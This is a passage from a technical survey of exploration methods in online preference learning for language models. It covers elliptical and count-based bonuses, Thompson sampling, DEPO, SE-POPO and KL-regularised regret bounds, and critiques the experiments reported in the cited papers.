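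Li and colleagues checked whether the exploratory bonus led to more nonsense by having GPT-4 rate responses from the last training iteration on a scale from 0 (fully coherent) to 3 (complete nonsense). The averages were 1.24 to 1.33 for DPO under the three penalties and 1.08 to 1.42 for the GEB variants, so the bonus did not visibly produce more nonsense. The bonus was also very weak. They recommend keeping it between a millionth and a hundredth of the size of the main loss, and found that a much larger bonus made the policy worse.

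## Can a language model's uncertainty be measured directly instead?

The bonuses in VPO, SELM, XPO and GEB do not track which responses raters have already compared, whereas an upper-confidence-bound bonus shrinks as comparison data accumulate. To build such a bonus for a language model, the learner needs an estimate of how wrong its reward could be for a given response, and that estimate has to fall when raters compare similar responses.

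### The elliptical bonus

When rewards are linear in d known features φ(x, y), with unknown weights θ, the estimate has a simple formula. The chance that y beats y′ then depends only on θ · ψ, where ψ = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) is the difference between the two responses' features. As in a linear bandit, the learner summarises its past data in a matrix, here built from these differences,

V = λI + Σ ψ_s ψ_sᵀ, with the sum over past comparisons s

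where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number that keeps V invertible. The elliptical bonus for a new pair is

b(ψ) = w · √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ)

The confidence width w limits how far the estimated weights can be from the true ones, measured on past comparisons. With high probability, the error in the predicted reward gap is at most w times the square root. The name comes from the set of weights that the data still allow, which is an ellipse when there are two features.

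In an invented example, the features are detail and humour, and the learner has seen 99 pairs that differ by 1 in detail only and three that differ by 1 in humour only. With λ = 1, V has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With w = 1, a new pair that differs by 1 in detail only gets a bonus of √(1/100) = 0.1, and one that differs by 1 in humour only gets √(1/4) = 0.5. Twelve more of the humour pairs would halve the humour bonus to 0.25, but it would stay at 0.5 if the twelve differed only in detail.

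The bonus has to use the difference between the two responses' features because a verdict gives no information about anything they share. For example, two equally funny responses might have features (1, 1) and (0, 1). Their difference is (1, 0), so the bonus is 0.1. Scored alone, the first response would get a bonus of √(1/100 + 1/4), or about 0.51. Most of that comes from uncertainty about humour, which comparing these two responses can't reduce.

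### An algorithm with the bonus and experiments without it

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, use the elliptical bonus to decide where the second response in each pair comes from. Their main policy, π¹, is the optimal policy for the maximum-likelihood reward, with no bonus. A second policy, π², maximises its uncertainty relative to the first:

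Γ(π¹, π²) = w · E[√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ)], where ψ = φ(x, π²) − φ(x, π¹)

Here φ(x, π) is the average feature list of the policy's responses to x. The second policy must also satisfy β · E[KL(π² ‖ π¹)] ≤ Γ(π¹, π²).

This condition follows from the formula for J in the first section. Under the estimated reward, π¹ is optimal and π² is worse by exactly β times the KL divergence between them. The estimate can be wrong about the gap between the two policies by at most Γ. For the true reward r, therefore,

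J(r, π²) − J(r, π¹) ≤ Γ(π¹, π²) − β · E[KL(π² ‖ π¹)]

If the right-hand side is negative, π² is certainly worse than π¹. The constraint therefore removes only policies that the data show cannot be the best.

Xiong and colleagues prove that this algorithm comes within ε of the best policy after about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, where 1/γ² grows like exp(2B) and B is the largest allowed length of θ. Unlike the VPO bound, this count has no factor that is exponential in 1/β, and the algorithm needs no earlier dataset with good coverage. But ignoring constants and logarithms, with B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the count is still about 260,000 for ten features and 43 billion for 4,096, a typical size for a language model's last layer.

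Xiong and colleagues did not run this algorithm. They call uncertainty estimation for neural networks an open problem, and they replaced the second policy with simpler choices. In experiments with a three-billion-parameter model, the second response came from the starting model. This method used 25,000 existing comparisons and 52,000 new ones, collected over three rounds and rated by a larger reward model. Its average reward was 2.67, compared with 2.15 for offline DPO trained on 77,000 existing comparisons. Their theory covers this version only if the existing data are diverse enough to make deliberate exploration unnecessary.

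A larger experiment with the seven-billion-parameter model Zephyr used the highest-scoring of eight sampled responses as the second response. This keeps the KL divergence from the main policy below log 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2, so the second response doesn't stray far. But it favours responses that the scoring model already rates highly, whether or not there is anything left to learn about them. After three rounds, the model's win rate against a GPT-4 model was 24%, corrected for response length, and it beat offline DPO by a large margin. Both experiments support collecting fresh comparisons, but neither tests the elliptical bonus.

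### Acting on one plausible reward function

Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, explores without computing a bonus. The learner keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, called the posterior, which gives more weight to functions that fit the data. In each round, it draws one function from the posterior and acts as if that function were true. As *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) explains, the learner therefore picks each action with a probability equal to the posterior probability that the action is best.

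In the second section's machine example, certainty equivalence stopped choosing the high setting once the odds against the correct model reached 16 to 1. If both models start out equally likely, a Thompson sampler still draws the correct one in 1 round out of 17, so it will soon try the high setting again, and the results will correct the error.

Tong Zhang showed in 2021 that ordinary Thompson sampling can explore too little when the true reward function is fixed and unfavourable to the learner's prior beliefs. His remedy, feel-good Thompson sampling, multiplies the posterior weight of each reward function by an exponential of the reward it promises. In its simplest form, and in this subject's notation, the learner draws r with probability proportional to

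prior(r) · exp(−ℓ(r, D) + α · J\*(r))

With a flat prior, the feel-good sampler's most likely draw is the reward function that Kumar and Becker's method would choose. In the machine example, a constant α of 5 was too weak to make that method return to the high setting. With the same α, the sampler draws the correct model 22% of the time, because the bias cuts the odds against that model from 16 to 1 to about 3.6 to 1. When the data are comparisons, the feel-good term needs centring for the same reason VPO's bias does.

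Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large neural network, so Dwaracherla and colleagues approximate it with an epistemic neural network. Their reward model takes an extra random input z, the epistemic index, and returns r(x, y | z). Each value of z gives a different reward function. Training fits all of these functions to the same preference judgments, while a penalty keeps the network's parameters near their random starting values. As a result, the functions agree where there are data and differ elsewhere. Sampling a random z then approximates sampling from the posterior.

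For each prompt, Google's small model Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate responses, and Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four ways of choosing two to send to the rater:

- Passive exploration used two ordinary samples.
- Boltzmann exploration favoured responses with a high estimated reward and ignored uncertainty.
- Infomax chose the pair for which the predicted verdict varied most across values of z.
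- Double Thompson sampling drew two values of z and took the best response under each, drawing again if the two were the same.

The rater was a simulator built on the larger Gemini Pro. Progress was measured by how often the simulator preferred the best of 100 new candidates, as ranked by the learned reward, to an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Double Thompson sampling reached high win rates with far fewer comparisons than passive exploration, and it also beat Boltzmann exploration and infomax. Infomax can waste comparisons on responses already known to be poor, because it gives equal weight to any reduction in uncertainty.

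The method works only on responses that the language model has already written, and Gemini Nano never changed during these experiments. In the first section's example, a good response appears once in ten thousand samples, so 100 candidates include it about 1% of the time. That is fifty times as often as two candidates would, but each comparison requires fifty times as many generated responses. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Zichen Liu and colleagues, 2024) also uses Thompson sampling but updates the language model during learning. Its posterior is an ensemble, a set of separately initialised reward models from which the learner draws one at random.

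### Counting responses that never repeat

Count-based online preference optimisation (COPO), which Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, adds an uncertainty bonus to the DPO loss. The learner maximises

−L_DPO(π) + α · E_π[1/√(N(x, y) + λ)]

where N(x, y) is the number of times the response has occurred in the data. Because almost no long text ever occurs twice, COPO replaces N with a pseudo-count, which also reflects similar responses.

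A small neural network estimates the pseudo-count by predicting coin flips. Each time a response occurs, the learner flips several coins, records each as +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict the results from the response's features. The flips are random, so for a response that has occurred m times, the best prediction for each coin is the average of that coin's m flips. The expected square of this average is 1/m. For example, after one flip the square is always 1. After four flips the average is ±1 with probability 1/8, ±½ with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so its expected square is 1/4. The learner therefore averages the squares of the network's outputs and takes the square root to estimate 1/√N, where N is the pseudo-count.

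The features are the last hidden state of a frozen language model, the numbers in its final layer after it processes the prompt and response. Similar responses have similar hidden states, so they share a count. For a response unlike anything in the training data, the estimated count depends on how the network extrapolates. If the network's outputs are near zero for that response, the estimated count will be very high even though the response is unfamiliar.

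#### From confidence sets to counts

Bai and colleagues start from the elliptical bonus and prove regret of order √T for linear rewards, then replace the bonus with counts. This replacement is valid for ordinary rewards under a policy that always gives the same response, but it loses information when the data are comparisons. Suppose raters have compared responses A and B 100 times, and C and D 100 times, but have never compared A or B with C or D. Each response has a count of 100, so all four bonuses are small, even though the data do not show whether A is better than C.

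The bonus also has little effect on very rare responses. Its gradient raises the probability of responses whose bonus is above the policy's average and lowers the others. If a policy produces A 90% of the time and B 10%, and their counts are 90 and 10, the bonuses are about 0.11 and 0.32, so probability shifts from A to B from the start. But the gradient for a response is proportional to its current probability, so it is almost zero for a response with a probability of one in ten thousand.

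#### The gain arrives before the exploration

Bai and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the 60,000 prompts in the UltraFeedback dataset. As in SELM, they collected training pairs over three iterations and used a small model, PairRM, to rank the responses. The table gives win rates in percent, corrected for length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's answers.

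| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, online DPO | 20.5 | 22.1 | 22.2 |
| Zephyr, SELM | 20.5 | 21.8 | 24.3 |
| Zephyr, COPO | 26.4 | 27.2 | 26.9 |
| Llama 3, online DPO | 30.9 | 33.9 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3, SELM | 31.1 | 33.5 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3, COPO | 33.7 | 34.3 | 35.5 |

COPO's bonus seems to improve training on a given set of responses, but the experiment gives little evidence that it finds better ones. Bai and colleagues attribute COPO's lead to better coverage of possible responses, yet it already leads online DPO by 5.9 points on Zephyr and 2.8 on Llama after the first iteration. Every method trains on responses from the same starting model in that iteration, so the bonus can't yet have changed which responses the ranking model judges. After two more iterations, in which COPO's exploration could have brought in better data, the leads are slightly smaller,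 at 4.7 and 2.4.

COPO's final lead over SELM on Llama is also small, at 0.9 points, while a win rate near 35% on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.7 points. Without the length correction, SELM leads 34.8% to 32.9%. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, COPO leads SELM 7.79 to 7.61 on Zephyr and 8.32 to 8.25 on Llama.

The result also depends on α. On Llama, the final win rate was 33.8% with α = 0.01, 35.5% with α = 0.1 and 34.8% with α = 0.5. The extra computation is modest, since the frozen model processes each response once and the counting network has only two hidden layers, with 32 and 20 units.

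### A bonus for neglected directions

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) returns to the elliptical formula with its method, DEPO. The paper argues that earlier bonuses are averages over the current policy's responses, and that these averages are hard to estimate well from limited past data. As a result, a policy may stop producing a kind of response after a few unfavorable judgments and not correct the mistake for many rounds.

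That danger is real, but using averages is less of a problem than the objection suggests. The bonuses in XPO and SELM are averages over the reference model's responses. An average over the current policy is also easy to estimate by generating more text, because it needs no preference judgments. According to the DEPO paper, such sampling is feasible, and DEPO avoids it only to save time. The better argument for DEPO is that most earlier bonuses ignore which comparisons have already been made.

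DEPO's features come from the frozen reference model. The learner averages the last-layer hidden states over all the tokens of a response and uses a fixed random projection to reduce them to 512 numbers, a construction adapted from work by Tuyls and colleagues (2025) on representation-based exploration. It then computes b(ψ) from the matrix V. The bonus is the average over pairs of

σ(β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)) + b(ψ))

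where y comes from the current policy and y′ from the second sampler. This is an optimistic estimate of the chance that y beats y′. It is also an average over the current policy, so for training DEPO replaces it with a sum over stored pairs. The printed training objective keeps only the term for y′ and gives it a plus sign, so it raises the probability of y′, where the definition would lower it. This may be a misprint.

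#### How much does the uncertainty matter?

In practice, DEPO sets w so that the median past comparison has a bonus of about 0.02, instead of using the confidence width from its theory. The typical bonus therefore stays the same size as the learner collects more data, whereas a true confidence bound would shrink.

The bonus is also small. For a stored pair, b(ψ) does not depend on the policy, so it affects training only by changing the slope of σ at that pair. A shift of 0.02 changes that slope by at most 2%, and for a pair with five times the median uncertainty, the change is at most about 11%. The extra term would therefore be largely unchanged if the learner measured no uncertainty. An experiment with b(ψ) set to zero would show whether the measurement helps, but the paper reports results only for typical bonuses of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1.

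The theory has a similar problem. For regret measured in win probability, the paper proves a general bound that grows like d√T, and another that grows like √(dT/γ) if every direction in feature space has an average squared difference of at least γ per comparison. The paper presents the second bound as an improvement for diverse data, but it can improve the rate by logarithmic factors at most. The theorem assumes that ψ has length at most 1, so the squared differences in all d directions add up to at most 1, and γ cannot exceed 1/d. At γ = 1/d the second bound also grows like d√T, and a smaller γ makes it worse.

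#### Results on Llama and on code

The main experiment trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations, with a reward model as the rater. The baselines were online DPO, XPO and POPO, whose bonus is the predicted chance of beating the second sampler's response, without the uncertainty term. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DEPO scored 41.6%, POPO 40.1%, XPO 38.2% and DPO 36.1%, with reported variations of about 0.6 to 0.7 points. The other differences were smaller. On MT-Bench, DEPO scored 8.45 and the baselines 8.21 to 8.38, with variations of nearly 0.4. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the training rater gave DEPO's answers an average reward of 0.66 and XPO's 0.64.

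Other results in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* make these small leads hard to trust. A second run with what appears to be the same default setting gave an average reward of 0.21 instead of 0.66. With α at a tenth of its default value, the average was −1.06, below the −0.02 of DPO, which has no bonus. It is odd that a weak bonus scores so much lower than both no bonus and the default one.

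The paper also reports that DEPO's comparisons covered more of the feature space than DPO's. Its measure of effective dimension, which is highest when differences are spread evenly over all directions, was 81% of the maximum for DEPO and 73% for DPO. But the 81% is inconsistent with the figure for DEPO's ten most heavily covered directions, which accounted for 59% of the total. By the paper's definition, the effective dimension is then at most 10/0.59², or about 29 out of 512, which is under 6%.

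In an experiment on programming problems, the verdict between two programs went to the one that passed more tests. Starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems, 18.8% of the medium ones and 9.7% of the hard ones. XPO, the best baseline, solved 58.4%, 15.2% and 9.4%. These are the paper's clearest gains on a task with objective verdicts, but it doesn't report how much they varied between runs.

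DEPO should take little more compute than DPO, although the paper gives no training times. DPO already runs the reference model on every response, so obtaining the hidden states takes almost no extra compute. V has 512 rows and columns, and updating its inverse after a comparison takes a few hundred thousand multiplications, far fewer than a language model needs to produce one token.

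## Which responses should be compared?

An exploration bonus influences which responses the policy generates, but how much the learner gains from a human preference judgment also depends on what the new response is compared with. If the other response is terrible, a win shows only that the new one is not also terrible.

### What a lopsided comparison costs

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is higher by z wins with probability σ(z). The learner has to work backwards from the win probability to z, so a small error in the probability becomes an error in the reward that is larger by the inverse slope of the logistic function:

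1/σ′(z) = exp(z) + 2 + exp(−z)

The last column of the table gives the number of comparisons that would estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.5.

| Reward gap | Win probability | Inverse slope | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 88,000 |

Suppose a learner wants to know which of two good responses, with rewards of 10 and 9, is better. If raters compare the two directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons separate them by two standard errors. If raters instead compare each with a response of reward 0, the two responses win 99.995% and 99.988% of the time, and the same certainty takes about 220,000 comparisons.

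Large gaps are common when a question has one correct answer. If a rater prefers the correct answer 99.9% of the time, the gap is 6.9.

This is why the regret bounds for VPO and XPO grow exponentially with the range of rewards. Their proofs convert errors in win probability into errors in reward, and the inverse slope can be as large as about exp(R_max), where R_max is the largest possible reward gap. VPO's factor is exp(2C) because its R_max is 2C. XPO's factor is the square of exp(R_max), or exp(2R_max), and it becomes exp(4R_max) when the bound is converted into a number of comparisons.

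Xie and colleagues called the exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model and noted that all earlier guarantees had it. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes it to the choice of pairs. The example with two good responses supports this explanation, since the Bradley-Terry model holds in both cases and only the response used for comparison differs.

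### Current policy or reference model?

The second sampler is the policy that supplies the other response. VPO draws both responses from the current policy, so they are often about equally good. XPO draws one from the reference model instead. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both from the current policy can stop exploration when β is small, even if the reference model often produces each of the good responses.

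For example, suppose the reference model writes each of two responses half the time and β is 0.05. After a few comparisons happen to favor the worse response, the better one's estimated reward is 0.5 lower, so the policy writes it only once in 22,000 samples. If both responses in each pair come from the policy, about one pair in 11,000 compares the two, and the rest contain the same response twice. If one response in each pair comes from the reference model, half the pairs compare the two, and the learner soon corrects its mistake. VPO's bonus does not help here because, with this reference model as π_cal, J\* depends on the size of the gap between the estimated rewards but not on which response has the higher one.

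*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) analyses VPO, XPO and SELM before proposing its own scheme, and gives an example of a similar failure. In the example, the learner's probability of producing the best response falls below exp(−r_max/β), where r_max is the scale of the rewards. With constant probability, the learner misses that response for about exp(r_max/β) rounds, and its regret grows linearly throughout. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 485 million rounds. XPO's theorem rules out such a long failure when the range of rewards is modest and there are few responses.

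Chen and colleagues have a different objection to comparing the policy's responses with the reference model's. Once the policy is much better than the reference model, it wins nearly every comparison, even when its response is far from the best. The results then provide little information about how to improve the policy further.

How much this matters depends on how often the reference model writes a good response. If one in fifty of its responses is about as good as the policy's, then one comparison in fifty is informative, however bad the other 49 are. An exponential number of comparisons is required only when the reference model almost never produces a response as good as the policy's, which is also when exploration is most needed.

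Chen and colleagues tested the choice of sampler without a bonus. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO for three iterations, drawing the second response from either the latest policy or the initial model. After the third iteration, the version that sampled from the latest policy beat the initial model 91.2% of the time, and the other version did so 89.4% of the time, according to the reward model that had also served as the rater. The difference was clearer in average reward, which after the second iteration was −3.35 with the latest policy as sampler and −4.09 with the initial model.

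For the third iteration, the published table gives −2.63 with the latest policy and −0.02 with the initial model, which would contradict the paper's conclusion. The two figures are probably swapped, because the paper's main results list −0.02 for ordinary DPO, which draws both responses from the latest policy. If they are swapped, the initial model was the worse sampler, although training against it still raised the average reward by about 1.5 in the last iteration.

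This experiment does not reach the range where the amount of data needed grows exponentially. A win rate of 89% corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.1 if the gap is the same on every prompt. The inverse slope at that gap is about 10, compared with 4 for an even match. Some prompts may have had much larger gaps, which the average win rate would not show.

### A bonus on the chance of winning

Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, changes both the bonus and the second sampler. It repeatedly runs POPO, one of the baselines in the DEPO experiments, which keeps the second sampler π_sam fixed. In each round of POPO, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from π_sam, asks for a verdict, and chooses the reward function that minimises

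ℓ(r, D) − α · G(r), where G(r) = E[σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))]

Here y comes from π_r, the optimal policy for r, and y′ comes from π_sam. G is the probability that y beats y′ if r is the true reward. As in DPO, the learner can replace r with β log(π/π_ref) and search over policies directly.

This bonus needs no centring, because G depends only on differences between rewards. It also cannot exceed 1. Unlike under VPO, widening a response's estimated lead soon adds almost nothing to the bonus. A single comparison that the response lost is therefore enough to keep its estimated lead finite. If π_r equals π_sam, G is one half for any reward function. The learner can therefore raise the bonus above one half only by favouring a reward function under which its policy would beat the sampler.

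POPO's regret is measured in win probability. In each round it is the probability that the best response beats the sampler's response, minus the probability that the policy's response does. Chen and colleagues prove that over T rounds this regret is at most about

√(d · T · log|R|) + β · T · C_KL

where d is the number of features that determine win probabilities, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and C_KL is the average of −log π_ref(y\*|x) for the best responses y\*. There is no exponential factor because the proof never converts win probabilities into rewards. (The paper prints the reciprocal of the α that its proof requires. As in VPO's theorem, α should grow like √T.)

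Against a weak sampler, however, a mediocre response and the best one both win almost every time, so a policy with small regret in win probability can still give mediocre responses. SE-POPO therefore divides training into K intervals. The first uses the reference model as the second sampler, π_sam. At the end of each interval, POPO returns a policy chosen at random from those it used, and that policy becomes π_sam for the next interval. POPO then starts again from the reference model.

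| Method | Second sampler | When most verdicts teach little |
|---|---|---|
| VPO | Current policy | The policy keeps writing the same response |
| XPO | Reference model | The policy is much better than the reference model |
| XPO, historical version | Even mixture of all policies so far | Most past policies are much worse than the current one |
| SE-POPO | Earlier policy, replaced at intervals | The policy is far ahead of the sampler, until the next replacement |

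### A reward gap of 10, closed in three intervals

Suppose the reference model's responses all have a reward of 0 and the best response has a reward of 10. For simplicity, each policy's responses all have the same reward. In every interval, the learner collects enough comparisons to bring its policy's probability of beating the sampler within 0.01 of the best response's. The last column gives the lowest reward the policy can have at that point.

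| Interval | Sampler's reward | Best response wins | Lowest reward of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.995% | 4.59 |
| 2 | 4.59 | 99.6% | 8.81 |
| 3 | 8.81 | 76.6% | 9.95 |

In the first interval, an error of 0.01 in win probability can mean a shortfall of more than 5 in reward. In the third, the same error can mean a shortfall of only about 0.06. To guarantee a reward of 9.95 with the reference model as the only sampler, the learner would need to get within 0.0000026 of the best response's win probability. At the rate in POPO's regret bound, this takes about five million times as many comparisons as the three intervals together require.

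The proof makes this argument general with a result called the preference-to-reward reduction. Let y\* be the best response, y the policy's response and y′ the sampler's. If r(x, y) is at most 1 above r(x, y′), then

r(x, y\*) − r(x, y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [P(y\* ≻ y′) − P(y ≻ y′)]

A response whose reward is at most 1 above the sampler's wins at most 73% of the time, so if the best response wins more than 80%, the difference in win probability is at least 0.05. The difference is also at least 0.05 if the policy's response wins less than 45%, because the best response wins at least half the time. In both cases the right-hand side is at least R_max, and the shortfall cannot exceed R_max. In the remaining case, the best response wins at most 80% and the policy's response wins at least 45%, so both reward gaps lie on the steep part of the logistic curve, where the inverse slope is below 7.

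The reduction does not apply to the reward of 4.59 in the first interval, since that is more than 1 above the sampler. But the policy must still improve. A response with a reward of 1 or less has a win probability at least 0.27 lower than the best response's, so a policy with an average shortfall of 0.01 must produce such responses less than 4% of the time. Each interval therefore raises the reward of most of the sampler's responses by at least 1, until they are within 1 of the best. After that, no response can be more than 1 above the sampler, so the reduction applies to every response the policy might produce.

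### What the theorem gives and assumes

Because the proof counts on an improvement of only 1 per interval, it uses R_max intervals, rounded up. The chance that the final sampler is not yet good enough adds up to about R_max² times the error in win probability, and each such failure can cost up to R_max. The final policy's shortfall is therefore about R_max³ times that error. Getting the shortfall down to ε takes about R_max⁶/ε² comparisons per interval, and the total is about

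d · R_max⁷ · log|R| / ε²

Chen and colleagues present this as the first bound for online RLHF under the Bradley-Terry model that grows polynomially with R_max. For R_max = 5, the factor R_max⁷ is about 78,000, while XPO's exp(4R_max) is about 485 million. For R_max = 10, the factors are ten million and about 2 × 10^17. A factor of ten million is still far too large to be a practical guide, but the example needed three intervals where the theorem would use ten, so the amount of data actually needed may be much smaller.

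The theorem requires Bradley-Terry preferences, a candidate class that contains the true reward function, and an exact solution of the training problem in every round. It also requires a very small β. The regret term with C_KL contributes to the final shortfall, so β · C_KL has to be below about ε/R_max³. If the reference model produces the best response once in ten thousand samples, C_KL is 9.2. With R_max = 10 and ε = 0.1, β has to be below about 0.00001. Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their experiments. As with XPO, such a small β may make the loss hard to minimise.

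The number of features, d, could also bring the exponential factor back. The theorem assumes that win probabilities are a weighted sum of d known features, whereas most earlier theory assumes that rewards are. For one prompt with a short list of unrelated responses, the difference doesn't matter, because d can be the number of responses. But if rewards are linear in ten features, win probabilities are not linear in the same ten, because the logistic function that converts rewards to win probabilities is nonlinear. Chen and colleagues extend their theorem by replacing d with a more general coefficient, but they do not show that it stays small when rewards are linear in the features.

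*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the problem. Its method, DEPO, also measures regret in win probability and replaces its second sampler at intervals, but it assumes linear rewards. The confidence width in its theory includes the inverse of the sigmoid's slope at the largest possible reward gap. This inverse is about 22,000 for a gap of 10.

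### What the practical version leaves out

Computing G during training requires new responses from the policy at every update, which Chen and colleagues found extremely slow. They tried reweighting stored responses instead, and this performed very poorly. Their practical version drops the policy's own response from the bonus and keeps only

E[σ(−β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)))], with y′ from π_sam

They prove that this differs from G by at most β/2 times an average KL divergence, so the regret bound still holds if β is small enough.

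Like XPO's bonus, the simplified bonus lowers the probability of the second sampler's responses. The only difference is that its push weakens as a response's probability moves away from the reference model's. With β = 0.1, the push loses only about a fifth of its strength when a response is 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model. The simplified bonus should therefore behave much like XPO's with a different α.

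Chen and colleagues also drew both responses from the latest policy in their language-model experiments and made that policy the new reference model after each iteration. The experiments therefore do not test the part of SE-POPO that removes the exponential factor in theory, which is a second sampler that stays fixed while the policy improves.

### Doing without a reward

Another way to avoid a dependence on R_max is to drop the reward. In Nash learning from human feedback, the learner estimates the probability that any response beats any other and looks for a policy that no other policy can beat. This allows for raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no reward function can represent. It also measures the policy against the strongest available opponent. If preferences follow a reward, a win rate of 49% against the best response corresponds to a shortfall in reward of only 0.04.

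*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that regret in this setting can grow as slowly as log T, with no factor exponential in 1/β. The theorem assumes a finite class of preference functions that includes the true one, and a minimax oracle, which exactly solves a game between two competing policies. All existing algorithms with logarithmic regret in this setting rely on such an oracle, and it is not known whether ordinary optimisation would be enough.

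## Does KL regularisation make deliberate exploration unnecessary?

Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO, which only samples from its current policy, can need a number of comparisons exponential in 1/β. Other papers prove that with the KL penalty, regret grows like log T instead of √T, and one of them gets this rate with no exploration bonus. These results are compatible because the bound without a bonus also contains an exponential in 1/β.

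### A problem where online DPO gets stuck

The lower bound uses an example with one prompt and two responses, a good one with reward 1 and an ordinary one with reward ½. The reference model generates the good response with probability p = exp(−1/(8β)), and the policy class contains only the reference model and the optimal policy.

Online DPO starts from the reference model and draws both responses from its current policy. If both are the ordinary response, the comparison adds log 2 to the DPO loss whatever the policy is, so the two candidate policies stay tied. The proof assumes the learner breaks the tie by keeping the reference model. Each pair then consists of two ordinary responses with probability (1 − p)², so the chance that the first 1/(2p) rounds all produce such pairs is a little over a third. In terms of β, 1/(2p) is ½ · exp(1/(8β)).

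With β = 0.05, the good response has a probability of 8% and the learner may be stuck for about 6 rounds. With β = 0.01, the good response appears once in 268,000 samples and the learner may be stuck for about 134,000 rounds.

All this time its regularised value is at least 1/8 below the optimum. Always writing the good response would raise the average reward by ½ · (1 − p), which is at least ¼ when p is at most ½. It would also add a KL penalty of β · log(1/p), which is exactly 1/8, so the net gain is at least 1/8. The theorem covers only β below about 0.18 because p must be at most ½. At β = 0.05, the actual shortfall is about 0.33. Drawing large batches from each policy doesn't help, and neither does offline training, because the reference model still writes all the responses.

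The 8 in the exponent could be much smaller. With p = exp(−0.37/β), the shortfall at β = 0.05 is still above 1/8, but the learner may now be stuck for about 800 rounds.

The exponential arises because the reference model in this example gets worse as β shrinks. If the good response kept its 8% probability, the wait would be about six rounds at any β. The theorem therefore shows that a small β makes it worthwhile to look for responses that the reference model almost never writes, not that a small β makes a given reference model hard to learn from.

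How soon the learner tries the good response also depends on how it breaks ties. A learner that favoured the policy with the higher optimal value would try the good response almost at once. XPO's bonus breaks ties this way for any positive α, because after a pair of ordinary responses it favours the policy that gives the ordinary response less probability.

### Why the penalty makes small errors cheap

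The case for easier learning starts from a formula in the first section. If r is the true reward and the learner uses the policy π̂ that is optimal for its estimate r̂, then

J\*(r) − J(r, π̂) = β · E[KL(π̂ ‖ π_r)]

Let Δ = r̂ − r be the error. The two policies differ by a factor of exp(Δ/β), apart from normalisation. When Δ is small, the first-order terms in the KL divergence cancel because both sets of probabilities add up to one. What remains is half the variance of Δ/β, so the loss is about

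Var(Δ) / (2β)

Halving the error therefore cuts the loss to a quarter. Without the penalty, a tiny error can switch the policy from the best response to a slightly worse one, and the worst-case loss is proportional to the error.

Suppose the reference model writes two responses equally often. One is better by 0.1, but the learner believes the other is better by 0.1. With β = 1, the loss is 0.005, and halving both the true and believed differences reduces it to 0.00125. With β = 0.01, the loss is 0.1, and the same change only reduces it to 0.049. The loss still falls roughly with the square of the error at β = 0.01, but only when the error is small compared with β.

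Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove a version for errors of any size. The loss is at most

(1/β) · E_f[Δ²]

where the average is over responses from a policy π_f, which is optimal for some reward function between the estimate and the truth. The squared error of a fitted reward typically falls like 1/n after n comparisons. If that holds for the responses π_f writes, the loss also falls like 1/n, and a learner needs about 1/(βε) comparisons to get within ε of the optimum, instead of 1/ε².

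They also prove a lower bound. For β below ¼ and ε below 1/256, there are preference problems in which every algorithm needs at least about

min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) · log N

comparisons, where N measures the size of the class of reward functions. The first term is smaller only when ε is less than β. In the worst case, then, the penalty speeds up learning only after the shortfall has dropped below β. For a learner with β = 0.01 that is still 0.1 short of the optimum, the fast rate has not yet begun.

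### Getting data where the errors matter

The loss bound depends on errors under π_f, but the learner has data only from the policies it has used. Three theorems address this mismatch in different ways.

**Two-stage sampling.** Zhao and colleagues' 2024 algorithm collects m comparisons on responses from the reference model, fits a reward, and computes the optimal policy for it. It then uses this intermediate policy to collect n more comparisons and refits the reward to everything. It has no bonus. With rewards between 0 and B, it gets within about ε of the optimum if, up to constants,

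m = (D²/β²) · e^B · log N and n = (1/(βε)) · e^B · log N

The coverage coefficient D² compares the squared error on any single response with the variance of the error over the reference model's own responses. It is large if the reference model rarely writes some response whose reward can't be inferred from the other responses. The first stage must be long enough to bring the reward error below β on every response, ignoring an additive constant for each prompt. After that, the probabilities that the intermediate policy and π_f give any response are within a fixed factor of each other, so data from one are good enough for the other.

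The two numbers add, so poor coverage adds a fixed number of samples, however small ε is. A companion result replaces D² with the largest ratio of a policy's probability for a response to the reference model's, taken over all policies within a certain KL distance of the reference model. That ratio multiplies 1/(βε), so the number of extra samples needed because of poor coverage grows as ε shrinks.

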